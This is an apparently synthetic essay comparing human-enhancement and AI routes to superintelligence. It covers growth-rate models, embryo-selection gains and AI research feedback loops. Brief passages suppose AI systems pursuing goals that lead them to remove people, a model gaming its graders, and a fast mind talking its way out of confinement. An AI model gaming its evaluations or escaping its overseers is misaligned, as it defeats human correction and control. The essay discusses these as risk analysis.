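# Human-driven and machine-driven routes to superintelligence: speed, control and the passing on of values

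## The two routes and the dispute about them

Superintelligence is a mind, or an organised group of minds, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It could arise by two main routes. On the human route, people make themselves or their descendants more capable through genetics, brain technology or culture. On the machine route, people build AI systems that then help to build better ones. Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, disagree about which route is more dangerous. Some would halt AI development and raise human intelligence instead. Others think a population of greatly enhanced humans would be harder to keep safe than machines.

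### The terms

"Far more capable" can mean several things. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which thinks like a human but faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) adds scale, describing AI systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of information in mind at once, and could replace companies or nations by combining into groups larger and more effective than any group of humans.

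The human route mostly offers the strong kind of superintelligence. Better genes might produce a better thinker, but not one who thinks a thousand times faster or can copy herself ten thousand times overnight. Software could in principle improve in all three ways at once.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. This threshold matters because AI research is cognitive work, so a system that reached it could take over designing its successors. That could start an intelligence explosion, in which more capable minds improve intelligence faster than their predecessors did. Humans could follow the same pattern if enhanced geneticists found better ways to enhance the next generation, but each round would take much longer.

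Alignment is the problem of making a capable mind pursue what its makers, or humanity, would want. Writers first raised it about machines. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes it as encoding human values, "or at least humane" ones, in an AI system's goals. The concern is that a system with other goals would need resources that people want to keep, and so would have a reason to get people out of the way. The same problem applies to any successor who will hold power over the rest of us, and much of the present dispute comes from writers who raise it about enhanced humans.

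The methods on the human route fall roughly into three groups. Genetic methods include gene editing and embryo selection, in which parents use polygenic scores to choose which of several embryos to implant. These scores predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Brain-based methods include implants that connect the brain to a computer. Cultural methods include better schooling, institutions and ways for people to think together. The last two groups overlap with the machine route. A good computer makes a scientist more capable, but if the computer comes to do the part of the work that matters, the growth in capability is happening in the machine.

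Whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, does not fit cleanly into either route. The copy would have a person's memories, attachments, habits and values, but because it would be software, an operator could pause it, copy it or run it faster. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes emulation as biological because it sorts minds by whether their functional architecture closely resembles the brain's. It puts brain implants, engineered organic brains and "neuromorphic" AI (coarse software imitations of the brain) in the same class and claims that all of them avoid the alignment problem entirely. That claim is too hasty, because a coarse imitation could reproduce enough of the brain's architecture to act intelligently without reproducing anyone's values, and an implant leaves its users with whatever values they already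 had. The claim is more plausible for emulation, since a good copy of a decent person would start out decent, though it would then live under conditions that no human has ever lived under.

### How the comparison began

The worry about machines is older than the comparison between the two routes. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, goes back to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) already used the word "explosion" for what happens once a machine can design a better one. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and added that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." He was describing what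 is now called the alignment problem, but he did not develop the point.

The standard statement came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Writers who quote this often omit the condition, but Vinge includes it. Good also held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

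Good thought that machine designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he gave much of his paper to a theory of how the brain stores meaning. If he was right, the two routes share their hardest step, and progress in brain science would advance both routes. But developers of today's large language models got a long way without any such understanding. The machine route therefore depends less on neuroscience than Good supposed, while anyone who wants to raise intelligence by working on the brain directly still has to wait for neuroscience to progress.

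Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was among the first to compare the routes. He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, and he thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on existing human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then building a machine that is all of that.

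Most of Vinge's proposals for amplifying human intelligence seem modest now. He wanted human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software to help groups deliberate, and an internet that people treat as a combined human and machine tool. He was right about the internet's importance, but although he classed it as a way of amplifying humans, the text people put on it became training material for AI systems. His view of how easy this route would be hasn't held up well either, at least for biology.

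Later authors mostly doubted it too. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that human enhancement would be the easier way, since the brain did not evolve for its owner to modify. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the list of routes that many people still use: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom thought biology could reach weak forms of superintelligence and that machines could go much further. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on the intelligence explosion, used the number of paths as an argument in its own right. He compared the explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can also come about in several ways, and noted that people tend to underestimate how likely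 such outcomes are.

That last argument is sound about probability, but it is little help in choosing between the routes. If an intelligence explosion is likely by one route or another, people still have to decide which to encourage, and they now disagree sharply about that.

### Where people stand now

Kaarel Hänni, who writes on AI alignment, thinks in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* that banning AGI and carefully improving humanity would be much better than creating AIs smarter than humans, for at least the next hundred years. His central argument is that a somewhat modified humanity would still have pretty good values, assuming that an entity's values are a fairly smooth function of its structure and that present humanity's values are pretty good. Humans largely defined good values by the values they already had, so similar beings who develop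 in a similar way have a decent chance of having good values too. He adds that growth would be slower, that smarter humans would fit into existing institutions, and that people already have long experience of raising humans. He lists only the advantages of the human route, and says explicitly that both options may be bad.

The researcher who writes as TsviBT also thinks that AGI development should stop and human capability should rise. He puts his hopes in reprogenetics, the use of genetic and reproductive technology to influence which genes a child inherits. A commenter on Hänni's note argues that uptake would be slow, gradual and visible, giving society time to regulate the technology and widen access. The commenter adds that parents could shift a child's traits but not aim them at a narrow target, because usable genetic effects account for only about a fifth of the variation at present.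 The result would be a broad continuum of ability rather than a clean split into two castes. This forecast is as much about markets and politics as about genetics, and the commenter concedes that it needs numbers to be very persuasive.

Yudkowsky also wants a halt. He thinks alignment is too hard for present researchers to solve in the time they are likely to have, so he hopes that governments will stop the development of more powerful AI and that biotechnology will produce people considerably smarter than today's best scientists, who will then solve it. He treats enhancement as a way to eventually reach safe machine superintelligence, whereas Hänni thinks humanity could go on improving itself for as long as it likes, perhaps forever.

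All three would work only if the halt held. Vinge thought this hopeless because, in his view, each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He presented this as a general truth about competition. It may be correct, but governments have had partial success in restraining some useful and dangerous technologies, and his essay doesn't discuss why those cases turned out as they did.

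Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disagrees. In a November 2025 essay, to which Hänni's note replies, Millidge concluded that a runaway growth of human intelligence "has a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment". He says one could only think otherwise by assuming that humans and their enhanced descendants have some intrinsic and ineffable access to human values that AIs lack. His case rests on the difficulty of correcting a human mind that has gone wrong. Engineers can stop an AI system, restore an earlier version and retrain it, but no one can do this to a person. He estimates that it would take huge advances in neuroscience to gain even as much control over human minds as developers have over today's AI systems. The only advantage he sees in the human route is that it would come late, probably in the closing decades of this century, which leaves more time to prepare.

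Millidge and Hänni are partly addressing different questions. Millidge asks what people could do if the more capable minds turned out badly, and Hänni asks how likely that is. They also differ over what the worst outcome would be. Hänni imagines enhanced humans who set up their own state and kill everyone else. He calls this a very bad thing to do, but says that the future would still be human and that this is pretty important. For someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, that is little reassurance, and the human route loses much of its advantage.

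The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers enhancement more practically, as a possible source of capable workers for alignment research. AI systems could do this research, but people would first need some success in giving them human-like values. What he calls enhanced human labour, such as whole brain emulations, might have human-like values by default and also do the research better than today's humans. He treats this as one option among several and does not claim that it must come before AI.

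Some people doubt that either route ends in an intelligence explosion. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, draws on the writer Ramez Naam to argue that people improve their tools using an enormous collection of other tools, and that each new tool tends to add to the collection rather than replace it. On this view, a brilliant chip designer, human or artificial, still needs factories, suppliers and specialised equipment, and a brilliant geneticist still has to wait for children to grow up. I find the argument strong against the idea of one clever machine improving itself in isolation, but weaker against a large population of AI systems that gradually take over running the other tools as well.

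Vinge himself described a world without an explosion, in which hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complex work of designing chips. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but the total computing power available to AI developers kept growing, so this reason for doubt is now less convincing. There are stronger reasons to doubt the human route, and some come from Hänni, who advocates it. He points out that brain volume is hard to increase, that the present gene pool holds a limited number of variants that raise intelligence, and that experiments on people would be expensive and perhaps illegal. He counts these limits as advantages because they keep growth slow.

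### Speed, controllability and value transmission

Each of these positions leans on one or more of three properties, and it helps to pin them down.

Speed is the rate at which the capability of the most capable minds grows. A simple equation separates two things that people often run together. Let $I$ be the capability of the minds that do the improving, and suppose

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{p}.$$

The constant $k$ reflects how long a round of improvement takes, and the exponent $p$ reflects how strongly gains in capability lead to further gains. Suppose the first doubling of $I$ takes ten years. With $p = 0.5$, the second takes about fourteen years and the third takes twenty. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes ten years. With $p = 1.5$, the second takes about seven years, the third takes five, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 34 years, so in practice the equation stops applying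 before then. Only the last case is an explosion in the strict sense that each doubling comes faster than the one before.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the dispute over Good's argument as a question about growth rates when minds reinvest their cognitive gains, which is roughly a question about $p$. The generation time of humans is a fact about $k$. So the human route could in principle explode and still be slow. (All of this assumes a scale on which "doubling" means something. IQ tests rank people against other people, with 15 points to a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, and they have no natural reading for a mind outside the human range.)

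Hänni compares the speed of development with the speed of human thought, a measure that matters alongside calendar time. In this comparison, slower steps allow more human thought to go into choosing each one, and they give a government that works at human pace a chance to legislate. A five-year process that is slow for a company may still be fast for a parliament.

Controllability is how far people can inspect, test, correct and stop a mind or the process that makes it. One can be much more controllable than the other. A government could stop embryo selection by closing every clinic that offers it, but still be unable to correct the adults those clinics had helped to create. An AI company may have complete control over a model on its own servers while nobody can stop the industry.

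Value transmission is the passing of values from existing minds to more capable ones. It is good to the extent that the later minds hold the values of the earlier ones, or values that the earlier ones would have endorsed after careful reflection. The second condition is needed because people change their minds for good reasons, and without it moral progress would count as failure. Value drift is change that the earlier minds would not have endorsed. Hänni relies on this distinction in *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*. He admits that a humanity which had grown for a million years would look as strange to us as a world of alien AIs, but he expects the human world to contain things of great worth that we can't yet recognise, because our own developing culture and laws would have guided each step. He would also allow AIs above human level if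 they are just smarter versions of individual humans, so he would permit emulation.

Passing values on faithfully does not make them good. A cruel society could pass on its cruelty perfectly, so Hänni has to assume that present humanity's values are pretty good.

Speed, control and the passing on of values do not always go together. Children born from enhanced embryos would be slow to arrive and easy to see coming, but people would have little control over their minds. Once the children were thirty, nobody could reliably read their intentions or return them to what they had been at twenty. Suppose instead that a developer finds in testing that an AI model has learned to please its graders instead of doing the work, shuts it down, and goes back to an earlier version. The developer has failed to pass on the intended values but has kept control, at least for as long as tests catch the fault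 and the model cannot get out of the developer's computers.

In the remaining case, values pass on well but control still fails. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that the prisoner would talk her way out. The prisoner could be an emulation of a kind and honest person, running at that speed. Her values on the first day would be as close to ours as anyone could ask, but she would live through about nine hundred years while her overseer slept for eight hours.

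## How fast human intelligence could be raised

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, and one round of selection adds a few IQ points. Methods that might add fifty points or more do not yet work in humans, and a child born by any of them would still take about twenty years to grow up.

### Choosing among embryos

An IVF clinic collects a woman's eggs and fertilises them. When the embryos are a few days old, a technician takes a few cells from each, and a laboratory reads the DNA at many places where people commonly differ. Software calculates each embryo's polygenic score, weighting each variant by how strongly it was associated with higher test scores in a large sample of adults. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. The procedure doesn't alter the DNA, so the parents are limited to the best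 embryo that chance has produced.

The expected gain, compared with picking one of the same embryos at random, is

$$\text{gain} = 15 \times r \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} \times E_n .$$

The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The correlation between the score and IQ is $r$, and $r^2$ is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The factor $\sqrt{1/2}$ is there because full siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the population. $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, or how many standard deviations the highest-scoring of $n$ embryos should be above the average one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

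If a score explains 12% of the variance, so that $r$ is about 0.35, the gain for a couple with ten embryos is 15 × 0.346 × 0.707 × 1.54, or about 5.7 points.

A better score helps more than extra embryos do. The gain doubles if a score explains four times as much variance, but going from ten embryos to a thousand also only roughly doubles it, because $E_n$ is just 3.24 for a thousand. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower figure for that hundredfold increase, about 1.7 times the gain, in line with a rougher approximation in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of $n$.

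For most couples 5.7 points is too high. One reason is that scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies confused the effects of genes with things that go along with them, such as belonging to a well-off group. Such information helps to predict which of two strangers will score higher, but not which of two embryos with the same parents will. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in up to 3,306 non-identical pairs from a British twin study. In adults the score's standardised effect on general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 within pairs. If the 12% score also lost half its correlation, the gain from ten embryos would fall to 2.8 points.

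Many embryos also fail. Karavani and colleagues cite data showing that 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. Others never implant. If failure is unrelated to the score, it has the same effect as a smaller $n$. A woman of 40 who starts with ten embryos has about four usable ones. If each of those has an even chance of leading to a birth, her gain is about 2 points with the full correlation, or about 1 with half of it. Ten is also a high starting number. The median IVF cycle gives five viable embryos, and Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Economist, says many couples get only two or three.

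These figures are averages, and individual children will vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case where the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything heritable. A child chosen from ten embryos would then have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. They also tested the method on 28 families with up to 20 grown children each, using height because they had no IQ data. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the average sibling in five.

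### Three generations of estimates

Published estimates of the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos range from about 3 IQ points to more than 11, almost entirely because they are based on different values of $r$.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. They estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same gain for a polygenic score that explains half of all variance in IQ. No such score existed then or exists now, so the estimate is better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast for parents.

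Karavani and colleagues used an existing polygenic score, which explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ in a sample of 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated the offspring, and found that selecting the highest-scoring embryo gave a mean gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. They expected the gain from ten embryos to reach about 7 points once researchers had data on roughly ten million people.

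Two companies now claim about that much with far less data. One is Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). The preprint on its score, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that it explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score's effect fell only slightly, from 0.406 to 0.355. The Biobank test has 13 questions, so part of the variation in its results is noise. After correction for this noise, the preprint's estimate of the within-family correlation with underlying ability is 0.448. At that correlation, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 7.3 IQ points, compared with 5.8 without the correction.

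The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability and not about one short test. Herasight's secrecy about how it built its score is a more serious problem, because outsiders cannot rebuild it. The company reports a similarly small loss within families for a comparison score built from published data, but Lin and colleagues used some of the same data and found a loss of half. Their adult estimate is imprecise, and they used other tests on a different group of people, but nobody has properly explained the gap. Until someone does, estimates of how well this kind of score works could differ by a factor of two between researchers.

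The other company, Nucleus Genomics, announced a score called Vitruvian in September 2026, promising parents 14 points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who do not select get an average embryo, so the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is half as large. Nucleus's whitepaper gives about 7 points for ten embryos and 5 for five. It also says that the score explains about 19% of the variance in underlying ability between siblings, which agrees with those gains under the formula.

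| Estimate | Variance the score explains | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | about 50% (ceiling) | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3%, unrelated people | 2.5 | 3 |
| Lin and colleagues, adult twins | about 2%, within pairs | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for test noise | about 20%, between siblings | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Nucleus's score, corrected for test noise | about 19%, between siblings | 5 | 7 |

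(The formula supplies both entries for Lin and colleagues and for Herasight, and the five-embryo entry for Shulman and Bostrom.)

The companies' figures are plausible as statistics about grown siblings, but there is much less evidence from embryos. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. A week before the Vitruvian launch, an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo in a batch; the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not use such screening yet. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* shows that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026.

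Present scores rely on common variants, which leaves them little room to improve. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that a perfect common-variant score would give about 9 points from ten embryos. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the common genetic variance. Raising that to 100% would increase the gain from 7 points to 9. To go further, researchers would have to measure rare variants. Twin studies put the heritability of adult cognitive ability, the share of its variation due to genetic differences, at about 0.6, according to *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*. A score that captured all of this genetic variation would give between 12 and 13 points.

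Couples may also want to select for traits other than intelligence. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. IVF accounts for only 2.8% of American births, so even if all of those parents selected for intelligence and their children gained 7 points, the national average would rise by about 0.2 points. Britain bans selection for such traits.

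### Many rounds without any births

A couple who select among their embryos get one round of selection per generation. In iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in 2009, technicians would run many rounds in the laboratory before anyone was born. They would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this fits several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to mature.

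Each round of choosing the best of ten raises the polygenic score itself by about 1.1 SD. Nine or ten rounds would therefore raise it by about 10 SD, or somewhat less in practice because selection makes the embryos more alike. At six months a round, that would take about five years. A variant called iterated meiotic selection would induce meiosis in cultured cells instead of using embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and passes on half of them.

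Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from individually chosen chromosomes, so it would need only one good copy for each place, rather than an embryo that happened to have good copies in every place. If each of the 46 chromosomes in a human cell contributes equally to the score, choosing the better of two copies for every place raises the score by about 3.8 SD, more than three times what a couple gets by choosing among ten whole embryos. With ten copies to choose from for each place, the increase is about 10.4 SD. Real chromosomes differ in size, which lowers both figures a little. The method doesn't require raising a new generation or repeating rounds of selection, but it does require moving whole chromosomes between cells without damaging them.

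Multiplex editing means directly changing many variants in one cell. Suppose 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects account for a heritability of 0.6. One extra favourable copy then adds about 0.16 IQ points, so a gain of 50 points takes about 300 correct edits. The Karavani paper mentions that babies with edited genomes had recently been born, so editing an embryo is possible in a crude sense. But Millidge says in a November 2025 essay that making edits reliable and hitting many targets at once remain major challenges. He expects any sensible programme to edit first and then use selection to weed out damaged cells. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research into heritable editing, with the stated aim of preventing inherited disease.

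The rounds of selection and the editing both require a healthy egg or embryo made from a cell grown in a dish. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom described rapid progress on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, and thought the technique could allow very large changes if it worked in humans. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues judged that it was not close to human use. Millidge, writing in 2025, says that scientists have done it in mice but not in people.

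### The fifty-point estimate

TsviBT, whose hopes for reprogenetics came up earlier, wants many people whose ability lies 7 SD above today's mean. That is about one person in a trillion, so nobody alive is likely to qualify. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he argues that today's scores are already good enough to get a long way. They explain more than 12% of the variance, so $r$ is above one third. Ten SD of selection on the score should then give

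$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 3.3 \text{ SD}$$

of IQ, or about 50 points. He thinks iterated meiotic selection could supply that much for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, if someone develops a way to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture.

A gain of 3.3 SD would bring the typical child of average parents less than halfway to TsviBT's target of 7 SD. Some children in a large group would score much higher, because selection on such a weak predictor leaves most of the ordinary variation between people in place. If the bell curve holds that far out, about one in 20,000 would reach 7 SD. TsviBT could also start from unusually able parents or wait for a better predictor.

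The one third is less certain than the 10. Selection works only through variants that affect the brain, so the relevant correlation is the one within families. The same selection gives about 26 points if that correlation is half the usual figure, as Lin and colleagues found, and 67 if it is as high as Herasight claims.

The calculation also assumes that each favourable variant adds the same amount however many others a person already has. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a squared term to their model and found no departure from a straight line within the range of scores they observed. But in a sample of a few thousand people, the highest score lies between three and four SD above the mean, so a genome at 10 SD would be far outside anything they or anyone else has measured. Millidge argues that people at the extremes are rare however many volunteers a study recruits, so going beyond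 the human range needs either statistical predictions that hold up remarkably well or a detailed account of how genes build brains. Breeders have pushed farm animals far past their ancestors, which suggests that the relationship can stay fairly linear over a wide range. Karavani and colleagues note that breeding has also given dairy cattle and broiler chickens serious health problems.

Another problem, much worse for editing than for selection, is that many variants in a score are only markers. They have no effect themselves, but people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. This doesn't matter when choosing among embryos, because the whole stretch of chromosome comes with the marker, but editing only the marker achieves nothing. If half of those 300 edits hit markers, the gain is 25 points instead of 50, with the same risk of damage to the DNA. Repeated selection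 falls in between, because each extra round of shuffling separates a few more markers from the variants they stand for. Moving whole chromosomes largely avoids the problem.

TsviBT himself considers the epigenetic step the main bottleneck. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that help to determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm have a special pattern of marks that an embryo needs in order to develop. A cell that has been through months of culture and selection has the wrong pattern, and researchers do not fully know what the right one is or how to give it to a cell. TsviBT suggests borrowing chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the correct marks. Until something like this works, the arithmetic above applies only to cells in a dish. Of all the objections, this one is the most likely to have a clear answer, because scientists can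 look for a solution in animals and will know when they have found one, whereas the question about the straight line cannot be settled without raising people.

### Twenty years to grow up

Selection in a laboratory could take months. Each cycle of an intelligence explosion through human enhancement would take longer, because each enhanced generation would have to grow up before it could improve the method.

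If the laboratory work takes one year and growing up takes twenty, cutting the laboratory work to a week shortens the whole cycle from 21 years to just over 20, a saving of less than 5%. Childhood is therefore almost the only limit on $k$ in the previous section's growth equation, and cheaper sequencing or faster cell culture hardly matters after the first generation.

Millidge guesses that it would take 15 to 30 years to develop all the technologies and deploy them widely, and at least 20 more before the first children contribute to science. The first enhanced adults would therefore arrive roughly between 2060 and 2075. If they improved the method as soon as they started work, the people who benefited would start their own careers between about 2080 and 2095. That allows perhaps two rounds of enhancement this century. The second generation would also benefit from ordinary scientists' improvements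 to the scores in the meantime, but those would come from normal research rather than an intelligence explosion.

Researchers also learn more slowly because of the delay. A laboratory can raise a score by 10 SD within months, but the score is only a prediction, and nobody can check how accurate it is at that level until the children are old enough to test. Early tests are also less informative than later ones. Twin studies put the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.2 in infancy, and Lin and colleagues found that the score's effect among unrelated people rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 in adulthood. A cautious programme would wait until the first children were at least ten before going further, while an impatient one would start a second and third cohort before anyone knew how the first had turned out.

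Money could make the cohorts large but could not make the children grow up faster. Millidge estimates a cost of about $100,000 per child, roughly the present price of IVF with a surrogate mother. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, about what he thinks is invested in AI data centres, would pay for ten million enhanced children annually, as many as are now born in China. The programme would also need artificial wombs, and he knows of no animal that anyone has grown in one from fertilisation to birth. A state that did this would see almost no effect on its research for two decades, then a very large effect within a few years.

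### Changing adults instead

A method that worked on adults would remove the twenty-year wait, so even a modest one would matter a great deal for speed. But there is a general reason to expect such methods to disappoint, which TsviBT calls Algernon's law. The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse and a man whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain and did not, the change probably does nothing for reproductive fitness or harms it. So if intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, any simple way of increasing it should have a drawback or be a change evolution could not have made.

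The law has large exceptions. Some drawbacks of intelligence no longer matter much. A brain that burns more energy was dangerous in a famine but is a minor problem when food is plentiful. Evolution may also have selected against intelligence beyond some point, perhaps recently, for reasons that no longer hold. People may accept lower fertility in exchange for higher intelligence, a trade that natural selection works against. They can use things that were unavailable to evolution, such as metal and radio, and they may think of better designs. They can also select much more strongly than nature did. New mutations, most of them slightly harmful, keep entering the population, and natural selection removes them at a limited rate. The genetic methods above rely mainly on this last exception, because they collect versions of genes that already exist in healthy people. For a drug to make a normal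 brain much cleverer, some exception has to apply to it too, and TsviBT dismisses most drugs, brain training and neurofeedback as too weak to matter.

Adult gene editing would put favourable variants into the brain cells of living people. Getting an editor into enough of those cells is difficult, and editors damage DNA. Even if both problems were solved, the effect would be limited because many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing. By adulthood, some are no longer active and some periods of easy learning have passed. TsviBT's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is several times what a couple can expect from embryo selection, and it could come years sooner because the patient is already an adult.

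Brain implants avoid the problem of development, but TsviBT says present devices provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so adding many more of them would do a lot of harm. Programmers also don't know how to write code that transforms neural activity in ways useful to the brain.

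For that reason he prefers connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. An implant could join distant areas of one person's brain by wire, which carries signals faster than nerve fibres do. Implants in two people could let them exchange signals directly, which might bring benefits with a hundredth as many connections, though he isn't sure it would make anyone better at hard philosophical problems. He also considers growing more than a hundred million neurons and transplanting them, which would require risky surgery and good neurons that nobody can yet make. Brain emulation would avoid the limits of the skull, but it would produce software.

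### Schools, tools and institutions

Culture has already raised measured intelligence by more than embryo selection could soon manage. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, amounts to about 15 points in fifty years and required no genetic change. Schooling probably caused part of it. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points.

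The rise did not continue everywhere. In Norway, scores on the test young men took when called up for military service peaked among those born in the mid-1970s and then fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) compared brothers and found both the rise and the decline within families. A change in which families were having children could not produce that pattern, so the cause must be environmental, perhaps schooling, media or health. Norwegians did not choose it or notice it in time to stop it. Environmental gains can disappear within a generation, unlike those from a favourable gene, which stays in the family line.

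It is also unclear how much of the rise was a gain in general ability. People improved far more on some kinds of test than on others, and a population used to abstract puzzles will do better at them without improving equally at everything else. Removing causes of harm also has limits. TsviBT wants eliminating lead poisoning to be a priority, but he does not expect it to do much for the most capable people, who are the most likely to find the next method of enhancement.

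Better tools and ways of working together can help those people, and can spread within a few years. TsviBT's examples include the printing press, the search engine, mathematical proof, and git, the software that lets thousands of programmers work on the same code. He doubts that anyone can speed this up much on purpose, because human thinking is largely invisible even to the person doing it. A research group with an unusually productive way of working cannot simply write it down for others to copy, and much of it depends on circumstances that the others do not share. The tools have spread much more reliably than the habits of the people who made them, partly because a computer program can be copied exactly.

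## How fast machine intelligence could rise, and what speed does to risk

Once developers have trained an AI system that can do AI research, they can run as many copies as their chips will hold. Every copy starts with everything the first one knew, so it can begin work immediately, without the years of upbringing and education a human researcher needs. If the copies find a better way to train or run models, the same chips can support more copies or more capable ones, which speeds up the research. This loop could lead to an intelligence explosion or fade out, depending on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much the research needs besides thinking, above all computing power for experiments.

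### A simple model of the loop

Let $S$ be the level of the software, measured by its efficiency, so that when $S$ doubles the same work takes half the computing power. Let $R$ be accumulated research, meaning all the effort that has ever gone into improving the software. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the research. Then, in suitable units,

$$S = R^{r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S .$$

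The first equation means that doubling the accumulated research multiplies the software level by $2^r$. The exponent $r$ is the return to research, which is low when ideas quickly get harder to find. The second equation holds because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research in a day.

Take $r = 1.2$. To double $S$, the AI systems have to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/1.2}$, or about 1.78. The next doubling needs 1.78 times as much new research, but the systems are now working twice as fast, so it takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. The same ratio holds for every later doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take about 9.2 times as long as the first.

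With $r = 0.8$, the research needed grows by a factor of 2.38 at each doubling while the speed only doubles. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. In the growth equation given earlier for the two routes, $p = 2 - 1/r$, so $p$ passes 1 exactly when $r$ does.

The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

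| Return to research, $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

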